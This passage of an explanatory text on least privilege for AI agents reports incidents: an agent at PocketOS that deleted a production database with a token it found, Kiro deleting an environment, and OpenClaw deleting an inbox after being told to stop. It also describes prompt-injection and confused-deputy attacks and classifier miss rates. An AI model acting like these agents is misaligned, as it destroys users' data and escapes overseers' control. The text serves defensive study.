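Peters-Gill and colleagues found a confused deputy in a system where agents give each other work. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of some job applicants' details to a colleague. A database agent fetched the details, which included a planted instruction, and the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third agent that sends messages. All three agents used CaMeL, and the first two kept to their plans. But the third agent's planning model treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so the agent followed the planted instruction too and mailed the applicants'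 data to an outside address.

The third agent was a confused deputy even though every agent in the chain had its own protection. The researchers fix this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter keep anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. In their larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The fix lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

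Foerster and colleagues found a gap that is harder to close. A plan for using a website may include a step for dismissing a cookie notice, and an advertisement disguised as such a notice can trick the agent into clicking it and landing on the attacker's site. The attacker steers the agent along a branch already in the plan, without adding any action. A policy check doesn't help much, because the effect of "click at this position" depends on what is on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the web requests that result from the clicks against an approved map of each site's operations. This makes the check somewhat more informative, but leaves open how to judge free text or effects hidden behind a valid request.

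CaMeL can also leak information without sending it directly. For example, a program might contact a website only if Dana's salary is above a certain figure. The request contains nothing private, but whoever runs the site can infer from it that her salary is above that figure. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated such leaks themselves. They also excluded from CaMeL's scope attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary.

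Somebody also has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues count among its main limitations. Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, avoids most of that work with one fixed rule. An action that changes something can go ahead only if the user's own request states every recipient, amount, file or destination it affects, or the user confirms the missing ones. This is close to Hardy's remedy, since the person who names the target also supplies the permission. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 attempts, and CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL while processing less than a fifth as much text. But CapLite doesn't control what a message says, and it has to ask Dana about Bob's address whenever she hasn't typed it.

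All of these designs eventually have to ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues consider the hardest open problem to be tasks where untrusted text has to lead to an action, such as reading a message and adding a meeting to the calendar if the message requests one. A fixed plan can handle that example, because a stranger could only add a calendar entry, but it can't handle "do whatever my accountant asks for in her email", because the email determines the actions. The agent then has to ask Dana to approve each one, and she may start approving out of habit, as many Windows users did.

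## PocketOS, 2026: an agent deletes a production database with a token it found

A confused deputy does harm because somebody misleads it, but an agent can also misuse a permission without an attacker. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, deleted the production database that the company's customers were using. The agent was trying to fix a minor problem in another part of the system, and it used a token that nobody had meant it to have.

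### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company used Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, and had set it to run Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its data was on servers belonging to a hosting company called Railway. According to Crane, events went like this:

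1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token to do this, so it looked for one, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
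4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give the service commands. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identification number.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database, and the backups on it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent used its permission to read files to find a token that gave it access to everything in a Railway account, much as a process can use one Linux capability to gain the rest of root's powers. It didn't need administrator rights on Crane's computer or a flaw in Railway's check.

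Recovery took about two days. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible." The newest backup Crane could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday morning customers came to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

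Railway restored the data on Sunday. Cooper told ABC News that the work took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data center failure. The API call had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. Usable copies therefore existed throughout the two days that PocketOS's customers worked without the data.

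### Whom each party blamed

Crane blamed both companies, but Railway more than Cursor. Railway's API had deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself. A token he had made for managing domains could also delete data, and he wrote that he would never have stored it had he known that.

Railway put more of the blame on the token and the agent. Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had called an outdated part of the API. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explained that a volume deleted from the dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. He conceded that Railway had not made it obvious how much access each type of token gave, and that the easiest choice gave too much.

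Railway's staff already knew that API deletions had no delay. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replies that API deletions are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. The customer didn't mention an agent. Railway had applied the 48-hour window to only one of two ways to delete the same volume, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

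News reports disagreed about the token. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) called it a "root API token", probably because Crane had written that every Railway token was "effectively root". Railway has no type of token by that name. Abdelwahab identified it as an account token, the broadest of four types, which Railway describes in *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent*:

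| Type of token | Where it works | What limits its actions there |
|---|---|---|
| Account | everything the user can reach | the user's own rights |
| Workspace | one workspace, which can hold several projects | no separate limit by action |
| Project | one environment of one project | no separate limit by action |
| OAuth, for other companies' apps | workspaces or projects the user selects | a viewer, member or admin role |

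Railway therefore did offer tokens limited to one environment, contrary to Crane's claim, but Crane was right that it offered none limited to a single kind of action.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane quoted Cursor's documentation, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production environments. He did not say whether this feature was on, or whether it could have recognized a deletion inside an ordinary web request.

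When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. Many reports called this a confession, but Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relied heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. A model asked about an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not be the real cause. The text of the deletion request, which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence, though it shows only what the agent did and not why.

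One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The deletion didn't go through Git, a program that tracks versions of source code, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. A person would still have understood that the rule's purpose extended to databases.

### Which remedies would have prevented the loss

If the token could only have added and removed domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request, whatever the agent's reasons for sending it. The agent could still have taken PocketOS's services offline by removing their domains, but adding a domain back is far easier than reconstructing three months of bookings. It might also have looked for a stronger token, though Crane doesn't mention another one within its reach.

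Railway already offered project tokens that work in only one environment, but separate tokens for test and production probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion by themselves. The token in the file was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services, presumably the live ones, so it would have been a production token. Separating the tokens helps only if the production token is stored where the agent can't read it.

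Narrow tokens can also be impractical. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a discussion on Railway's forum, one user reports that project tokens fail for some changes to a service's settings, and that the next narrowest option is a token for the whole workspace. People who run into such failures are likely to choose the broader token next time, as Windows XP users chose administrator accounts.

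A sandbox that confined the agent to the project's folder would have prevented the loss only if the file containing the token was outside that folder. Crane describes the file only as unrelated to the task, and Abdelwahab places it on the user's machine, but neither says whether it was in the project's folder. Limiting the agent to the files it needed would have excluded the token in either case, but a programmer looking for the cause of a fault seldom knows in advance which files those are.

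Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and doesn't store them in files. Connecting through the server wouldn't have stopped this agent either, unless Crane had also removed or canceled the old token.

A 48-hour delay before deletion would have reduced the loss to a short interruption, because Crane knew about the problem within ten minutes and could have reversed it. Railway added the delay to its API within days, but it protects only against some kinds of destruction. The customer in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*, learned in May that the grace period applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping its contents. Another customer, who had deleted data with a command inside the database, was told in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that this was a very different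 situation from PocketOS's. An agent that finds the database's password instead of a Railway token could delete data in the same way.

Crane first demanded a confirmation step that an agent could not complete, such as a text message to the owner. Since nobody at PocketOS wanted a deletion, this would very likely have prevented the loss. It would also have interrupted every script that deletes old volumes unattended, and the people receiving the messages might have learned to approve them without reading. A delay avoids both problems, provided someone notices the deletion in time.

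Backups that the token could not delete saved the data, but they did not prevent the outage. They would have helped sooner if Crane had controlled them. In *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway tells customers that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends copying the database elsewhere on a schedule, such as nightly. With a nightly copy, Crane could have restored the database on Friday afternoon, missing only the last day's bookings. Railway suggests storing the copies either in a separate storage area on Railway or with another company. Only copies stored with another company would be safe from an account token, which can presumably delete the storage area as well.

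### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, led to a public argument about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. The Decoder summarized a Financial Times report on it in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. According to four people who spoke to the newspaper, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

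Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

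The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false." A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so. A more limited role or a better choice would have prevented the outage, so "not AI" is too strong, at least if the newspaper's sources described Kiro's actions correctly. Amazon is right that the permissions needed fixing, and its main fix was to require a colleague's review for anyone seeking access to production. Amazon could do this without finding out why Kiro chose to delete the environment.

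### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. This time it started deleting messages and kept going after she told it from her phone to stop. She ran to the Mac mini it was running on and shut the agent down there.

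TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 messages, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the host program replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it. A few weeks of success on the test inbox were therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave with a larger one.

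### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is text that a model takes into account when it chooses an action, while a permission is a rule that another program applies after the model has chosen. The host program can lose Yue's instruction in a summary, but a restriction kept on the mail service's own computers would still apply. The messages she sent from her phone to stop the agent were further instructions, whereas ending the process on the Mac mini worked regardless of what the model did with those messages.

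Yue wanted only suggestions, so a read-only token for her mail would have been enough, and the mail service would have rejected every deletion. Her instruction to "confirm before acting" relied on the model to ask, but the host program could have enforced it by holding each deletion until she answered. Amazon says Kiro requests authorization by default, though users can configure which actions it may take.

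Instructions can fail in several ways. Yue's instruction disappeared, and the rule against destructive git commands didn't mention databases. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Experiments can estimate how often agents exceed their instructions, but even a low rate is worrying when one mistake can delete a company's data.

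Permissions fail too, usually because someone made them too broad. At both PocketOS and AWS, the access checks worked as configured but allowed more than the job required. The program that enforces a limit can also have bugs. A member of Cursor's team blamed the December incident on a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. But a company can fix a bug or narrow a role and then test whether the system refuses a particular request. A successful test of an instruction shows only that the model complied that time.

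Some of what people want from an agent is hard to write as a permission. Deleting an unused staging volume might have been a reasonable way to fix PocketOS's problem. A token can allow or forbid volume deletion in staging, but Railway's check can't determine whether anyone still needs a particular volume. If the token allows deletion, the agent has to decide that, and the 48-hour delay gives its user time to correct a mistake.

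## Claude Code: approval prompts, sandboxes and an automatic reviewer

A narrow permission protects data reliably, but somebody has to decide in advance what the agent will need. Companies that make coding agents have also tried to control each action as it arises. Anthropic has used three methods in its coding agent, Claude Code. At first a person approved each command. Later the operating system limited what commands could reach, and now a second model reviews them. All three methods started from the same access. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, normally from the programmer's account, and can use the files there, the network and the shell, which is the program that carries out typed commands and starts other programs.

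### A prompt before each command

Suppose Dana asks Claude Code why a test in her program fails. In the original design, the agent could read files freely but had to show her an approval prompt before editing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because the average user was a developer who could understand what a command would do. The prompts had a better chance of working than those of User Account Control because they showed Dana the exact command, not just the name of a program.

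She can avoid some prompts by writing rules. In Anthropic's format, a rule names a tool and then, in parentheses, the uses it covers. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run her tests without asking.

Claude Code users approved nearly every approval prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it was 97 percent. Both rates are higher than the 89 to 91 percent that Microsoft measured for Windows Vista, and Anthropic took them as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex.

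As with Vista, high approval rates alone don't show that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer can't get tired or bored, yet it approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. The rise in users' approval rate from 93 to 97 percent could mean that they had become less careful or that newer models made fewer objectionable requests.

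Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of requests to carry out a single action. Users evidently do refuse when they have an opinion. But a programmer may reject a plan because they disagree with how it would build something, without thinking it dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care.

The ways people avoided the prompts are better evidence that the design was failing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. About 62 percent of users had at some time switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for the shell. Anthropic counted 5 percent whose rule allowed any command and another 43 percent whose rule allowed any program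 in a language such as Python, which has almost the same effect. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, but between about a quarter and a half of users had given the agent practically unlimited use of the shell. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI had the same kind of Python rule.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step. This can work for a mistake that takes several minutes to develop, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

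### Limits on the shell and everything it starts

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for shell commands. A command that stays within the sandbox's limits can run without a prompt, because the operating system stops it from going further. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives the default limits:

- Commands can change files only in the folder where Dana is working. They can read the rest of the computer, apart from a few folders.
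- Commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to approved domains. A request for a new domain causes a prompt.

Each limit depends on the other. If Dana's agent had only the file limit, an attacker who tricked it could make it read the keys she uses to log in to other computers and send them to the attacker. If it had only the network limit, the agent could change a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and that program could use the network freely.

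Commands can read almost everything by default, so the default setting relies heavily on the network limit. A sandbox like this would have let PocketOS's agent read the file with the token, wherever the file was. The deletion request would have failed only if nobody had approved Railway's domain, and a company that runs its services on Railway could easily have approved it. Users can add their own restrictions, such as blocking everything in their home folder except the current project.

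The limits have to cover every process a command starts, because the shell can do the work of almost any other tool. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, and a rule can forbid either, but lecture slides from UT Austin show that this may achieve little. A rule that stops the Read tool from opening Dana's login keys doesn't stop the shell command `cat` from printing the same file. Rules that match the text of a command have a similar weakness. The command `npm test` looks harmless, but it runs whatever Dana's project defines as its tests, and those can start further programs. The sandbox avoids this problem because the kernel applies the same limits to the shell and every process that descends from it.

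*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports on Claude Opus 5 working through 45 tasks in Claude Code without its file-editing tools. The model edited files through the shell instead, and the number of tasks it passed was within one of its normal result. Removing an agent's editing tools to make it read-only therefore restricts it very little if it still has the shell.

The number was also within one when the researchers removed the shell and kept the editing tools. With only 45 tasks, they could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that some work doesn't need the shell, and that removing the shell reduces an agent's power far more than removing a tool the shell can replace.

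Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84 percent, a figure from internal testing, according to a summary of the announcement on learn-anthropic.pages.dev. Fewer prompts may not make people read the remaining ones more carefully, since Vista's approval rate didn't fall when its prompts became rarer. But the sandbox doesn't rely on careful reading the way Vista's design did, because most of the prompts it removed were for actions that can no longer reach anything outside its limits.

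The sandbox has several gaps. It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in file tools, which follow the agent's own permission rules, or its control of the screen, which happens on the user's real desktop. Some programs don't work inside the sandbox, and the agent can run a command outside it with the user's approval. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without it. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, although an administrator can change the setting to block commands instead.

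Approving a domain can also allow more than intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, must be able to contact Anthropic's own servers. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because the domain was on the approved list. Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as a grant of every function reachable through that domain, rather than as a safe destination. Similarly, a program with CAP_SYS_ADMIN gets every operation that Linux developers have put under it. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the proxy accept only requests that carried the session's own token.

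Limits of this kind matter most when the agent has no reason to doubt its instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, being good at following the user did not make the agent safer. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the destination would have prevented the theft.

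OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for permission. By default, Codex can change files only in its workspace and has no network access, and it asks before going beyond either limit. Because the settings are separate, a user can turn off the prompts and leave Codex to work within the sandbox's limits. A full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the prompts, and Trębacz and colleagues list frustration with the restrictions as a reason people choose it.

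### A second model as the reviewer

In March 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Code's users an alternative to approving actions themselves. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier judges whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers that August. Version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). An action goes through these steps:

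1. Claude Code allows it immediately if it only reads something, edits a file in the project's folder or matches a narrow rule the user has written. A few sensitive locations are exceptions.
2. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and requests to the web. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it answers.
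4. If it still decides to block, Claude receives a refusal and tries to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

When Dana switches to auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows all Python programs. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier.

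The classifier receives Dana's messages and most of Claude's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of users' standing instructions. It doesn't receive what Claude wrote about its own actions, because Claude might give a persuasive but mistaken reason why a deletion was safe. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages Claude has read, because an attacker may have written them. A separate program scans that material before Claude sees it and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

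Without this material, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked something up or guessed it. If Dana says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine where the agent got that number. Anthropic accepted this limitation so that hostile text couldn't easily influence the classifier. The classifier also did worse on one of Anthropic's tests when it had the material.

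The classifier's instructions are mainly about consent. The user has to have authorized an action, and it isn't enough that the action helps toward the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to what happened at PocketOS, an agent runs into a login error and starts searching settings files for other tokens. The classifier should block this because those tokens may be meant for a different task.

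OpenAI's reviewer, released in April 2026, has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it considers only actions that Codex would otherwise have had to ask a person to approve, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 in the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. The reviewer also receives tool outputs and can look things up, so it can check where a job number came from, but it is more exposed to text from an attacker.

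### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier in March. One used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, almost all presumably harmless. Another used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the third used 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data thefts missed |
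|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed most unnecessary refusals but also reversed some correct ones. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found those cases because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

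Anthropic judged a 17 percent miss rate to be a large improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who had been checking each action carefully. The comparison therefore depended on how carefully people checked, which the approval rates could not show.

The study Anthropic published in August tested this directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run.

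The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both allowed 110. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone.

The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not account for the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, and fewer prompts would have helped these testers only a little.

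Anthropic was testing its own product a week before making it the default. The testers were not protecting their own work, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes the testers' result more worrying, but such commands are also the easiest for the classifier to catch. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. Still, even if programmers protecting their own files stopped five times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would do worse than auto mode.

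The same announcement also reports results from real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These results are harder to interpret because people chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

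Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But with permission prompts off and no reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. The attacks had also been designed for an older model. Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation.

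An independent test had already given a much worse result for a different kind of task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent should act on, how much it could affect or how risky the action was. The tasks were cleaning up code branches and leftover files from earlier work, canceling jobs and restarting services, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of those that went too far.

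Part of the difference arises because the classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, which were edits inside the project's folder. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can check them with version control. Version control records changes to source code, but some of the edits in this test affected more than source code.

The classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the excessive actions among the 160 it did review, so that isn't the main reason. It blocked 29.7 percent of the excessive actions and 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks its decisions were no better than chance.

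Anthropic's analysis suggests why. In most of the misses it examined in March, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but mistook something the user said for permission. The August study tested whether a reviewer could recognize a command that was dangerous in itself, while Ji and colleagues tested whether it could work out how far a vague request extended, when the command might be reasonable for a different target. In one such request, described in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up a folder. Deleting old files fits that request in general terms, but the agent deletes an old settings file that turns out to be the only copy of the production passwords.

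Auto mode can therefore recognize danger well but still misjudge what the user has allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's to the different tasks and do not think the figures conflict. They chose only ambiguous requests, and neither test measures how common these are in real work. Reasonable people might also disagree about what some of the requests allowed. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and added many rules, so the current version may do better.

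### Whether a reviewer is a form of least privilege

Auto mode does not strictly satisfy least privilege, because the agent still has every right in Dana's row of the access matrix. If the classifier approves a command, rightly or wrongly, the command runs with all of her access unless a sandbox limits it. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and containing what it can do.

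Someone could reply that Dana cares about which actions succeed, not where the system enforces the rule. A reviewer that refused every action her request didn't call for would limit the agent to what its job needed. It could also be more precise than most permissions, for instance by letting the agent delete a file she had named but not another in the same folder. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action, enforcing least privilege on a permission Claude was about to grant.

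This reply is only as persuasive as the reviewer is accurate. If the agent's sandbox doesn't contain the password file, the agent can't delete it, no matter how anyone interprets "clean up this folder". With a reviewer, the file's safety depends on the kind of judgment the classifier got wrong in Ji and colleagues' test. An administrator can also list everything a sandboxed command can change, but can't do so for an agent with a reviewer. Testing can only estimate how often the reviewer makes mistakes on a certain kind of task.

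Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI describes its reviewer in similar terms. Microsoft similarly would not call User Account Control a security boundary.

If Dana tells Claude Code not to publish her changes, the classifier will block any attempt to publish them until she withdraws the instruction. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so context compaction can remove it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

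A reviewer may also lead people to give agents more power. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but it acknowledges that each failure could now do more of the damage that least privilege is meant to limit.

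Auto mode is still an improvement on what many users had. A quarter of sessions ran with prompts off and had almost no checks, and auto mode adds one. It also sets aside the broad rules that users had written to avoid prompts, which withdraws some standing permissions that few tasks needed.

Codex is closer to least privilege because its reviewer handles only exceptions to a limit that the operating system enforces. In OpenAI's illustration, 93 percent of actions stayed inside the sandbox, where a mistake by the reviewer could not have given them more access. OpenAI requires a sandbox when its own staff use Codex. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, but it doesn't require one. With a sandbox, the reviewer can focus on questions that file and network limits can't resolve, such as whether a user who asked for a cleanup still wants a particular file.

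## Windows 11: separate accounts and containers for agents

Claude Code's sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, but the commands still run under the programmer's account. Windows 11 can now give an agent its own account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced the idea along with Copilot Actions, an agent that operates programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Since June 2026 Microsoft has also offered containers, which restrict an agent's programs even if they run under the user's account.

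### An account and a desktop for the agent

Suppose Dana wants to use Copilot Actions on the laptop she shares with Sam. In Microsoft's preview it works like this:

1. Dana, who is an administrator, turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features". It is off by default, and turning it on affects everyone who uses the computer, including Sam.
2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights.
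3. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can see little of what Dana is doing on hers, and she can keep working.
4. When the agent tries to open a file, Windows checks the agent's account, not Dana's. She can share a file with the agent in the same way as she would with Sam.
5. She can watch the agent's progress and take over at any time.

The agent now has its own row in the access matrix. But it has one row for all its tasks, so unless somebody keeps editing that row, it has to include the permissions for everything Dana uses the agent for.

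Windows can also distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's, because the programs the agent starts run under the agent's own account. Microsoft wants agents to produce activity logs that Windows can check against a tamper-evident record.

Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that the workspace rests on "recognized security boundaries", and that it would fix flaws in them under its usual security rules. That is a stronger promise than it made for User Account Control or now makes for Administrator Protection. But the boundary protects only what is on Dana's side, so her safety depends largely on what she and Windows share with the agent.

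### Six folders for one task

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the help page for the preview, says that agents should always follow least privilege. They must not have permissions that the user who starts them lacks, "including administrative rights", and their permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound". This wording doesn't rule out administrator rights for an administrator's agent, but the preview gives agents standard accounts.

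The preview's file permissions were much broader than the rule. In November 2025, turning on the setting let agents read and change a user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders together. Users could withdraw this access only by turning the whole feature off. An agent could also use any folder open to all accounts on the computer and, by default, any app installed for all users.

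If Dana asks this agent to rename her vacation photos by date, it only needs to read the dates and change file names in one folder. But it can also read and change her budget in Documents, and open anything she has downloaded from strangers. If one of the apps installed for all users is a web browser, the agent may also be able to send out what it has read, which would give it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

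The separate account still protects settings and saved logins, such as a mail token, because Windows programs normally keep them in a part of the user's files that the agent can't open. The account does not protect a password that Dana has typed into a document.

Write access also gives the agent an indirect way to use Dana's rights. If the agent changes a script in Documents and she later runs it, the changed version runs under her account.

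Microsoft improved the preview in December 2025 by making Windows ask before letting an agent use the folders and by adding a settings page where people could choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. But every choice still covered all six folders, so Dana could not let an agent into Pictures and keep it out of Documents. "Ask every time" came closer to a time-limited permission, while "Allow always" had no end date.

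The feature was experimental, and Microsoft said it would add finer controls before a general release. A file picker would have worked well for the photos, but Microsoft had a practical reason to start with broad access, since nobody knows in advance whether Dana's next request will be about photos or tax forms.

Microsoft also says it wants users to approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes. Taken literally, this would require far too many prompts, as it would have on Android.

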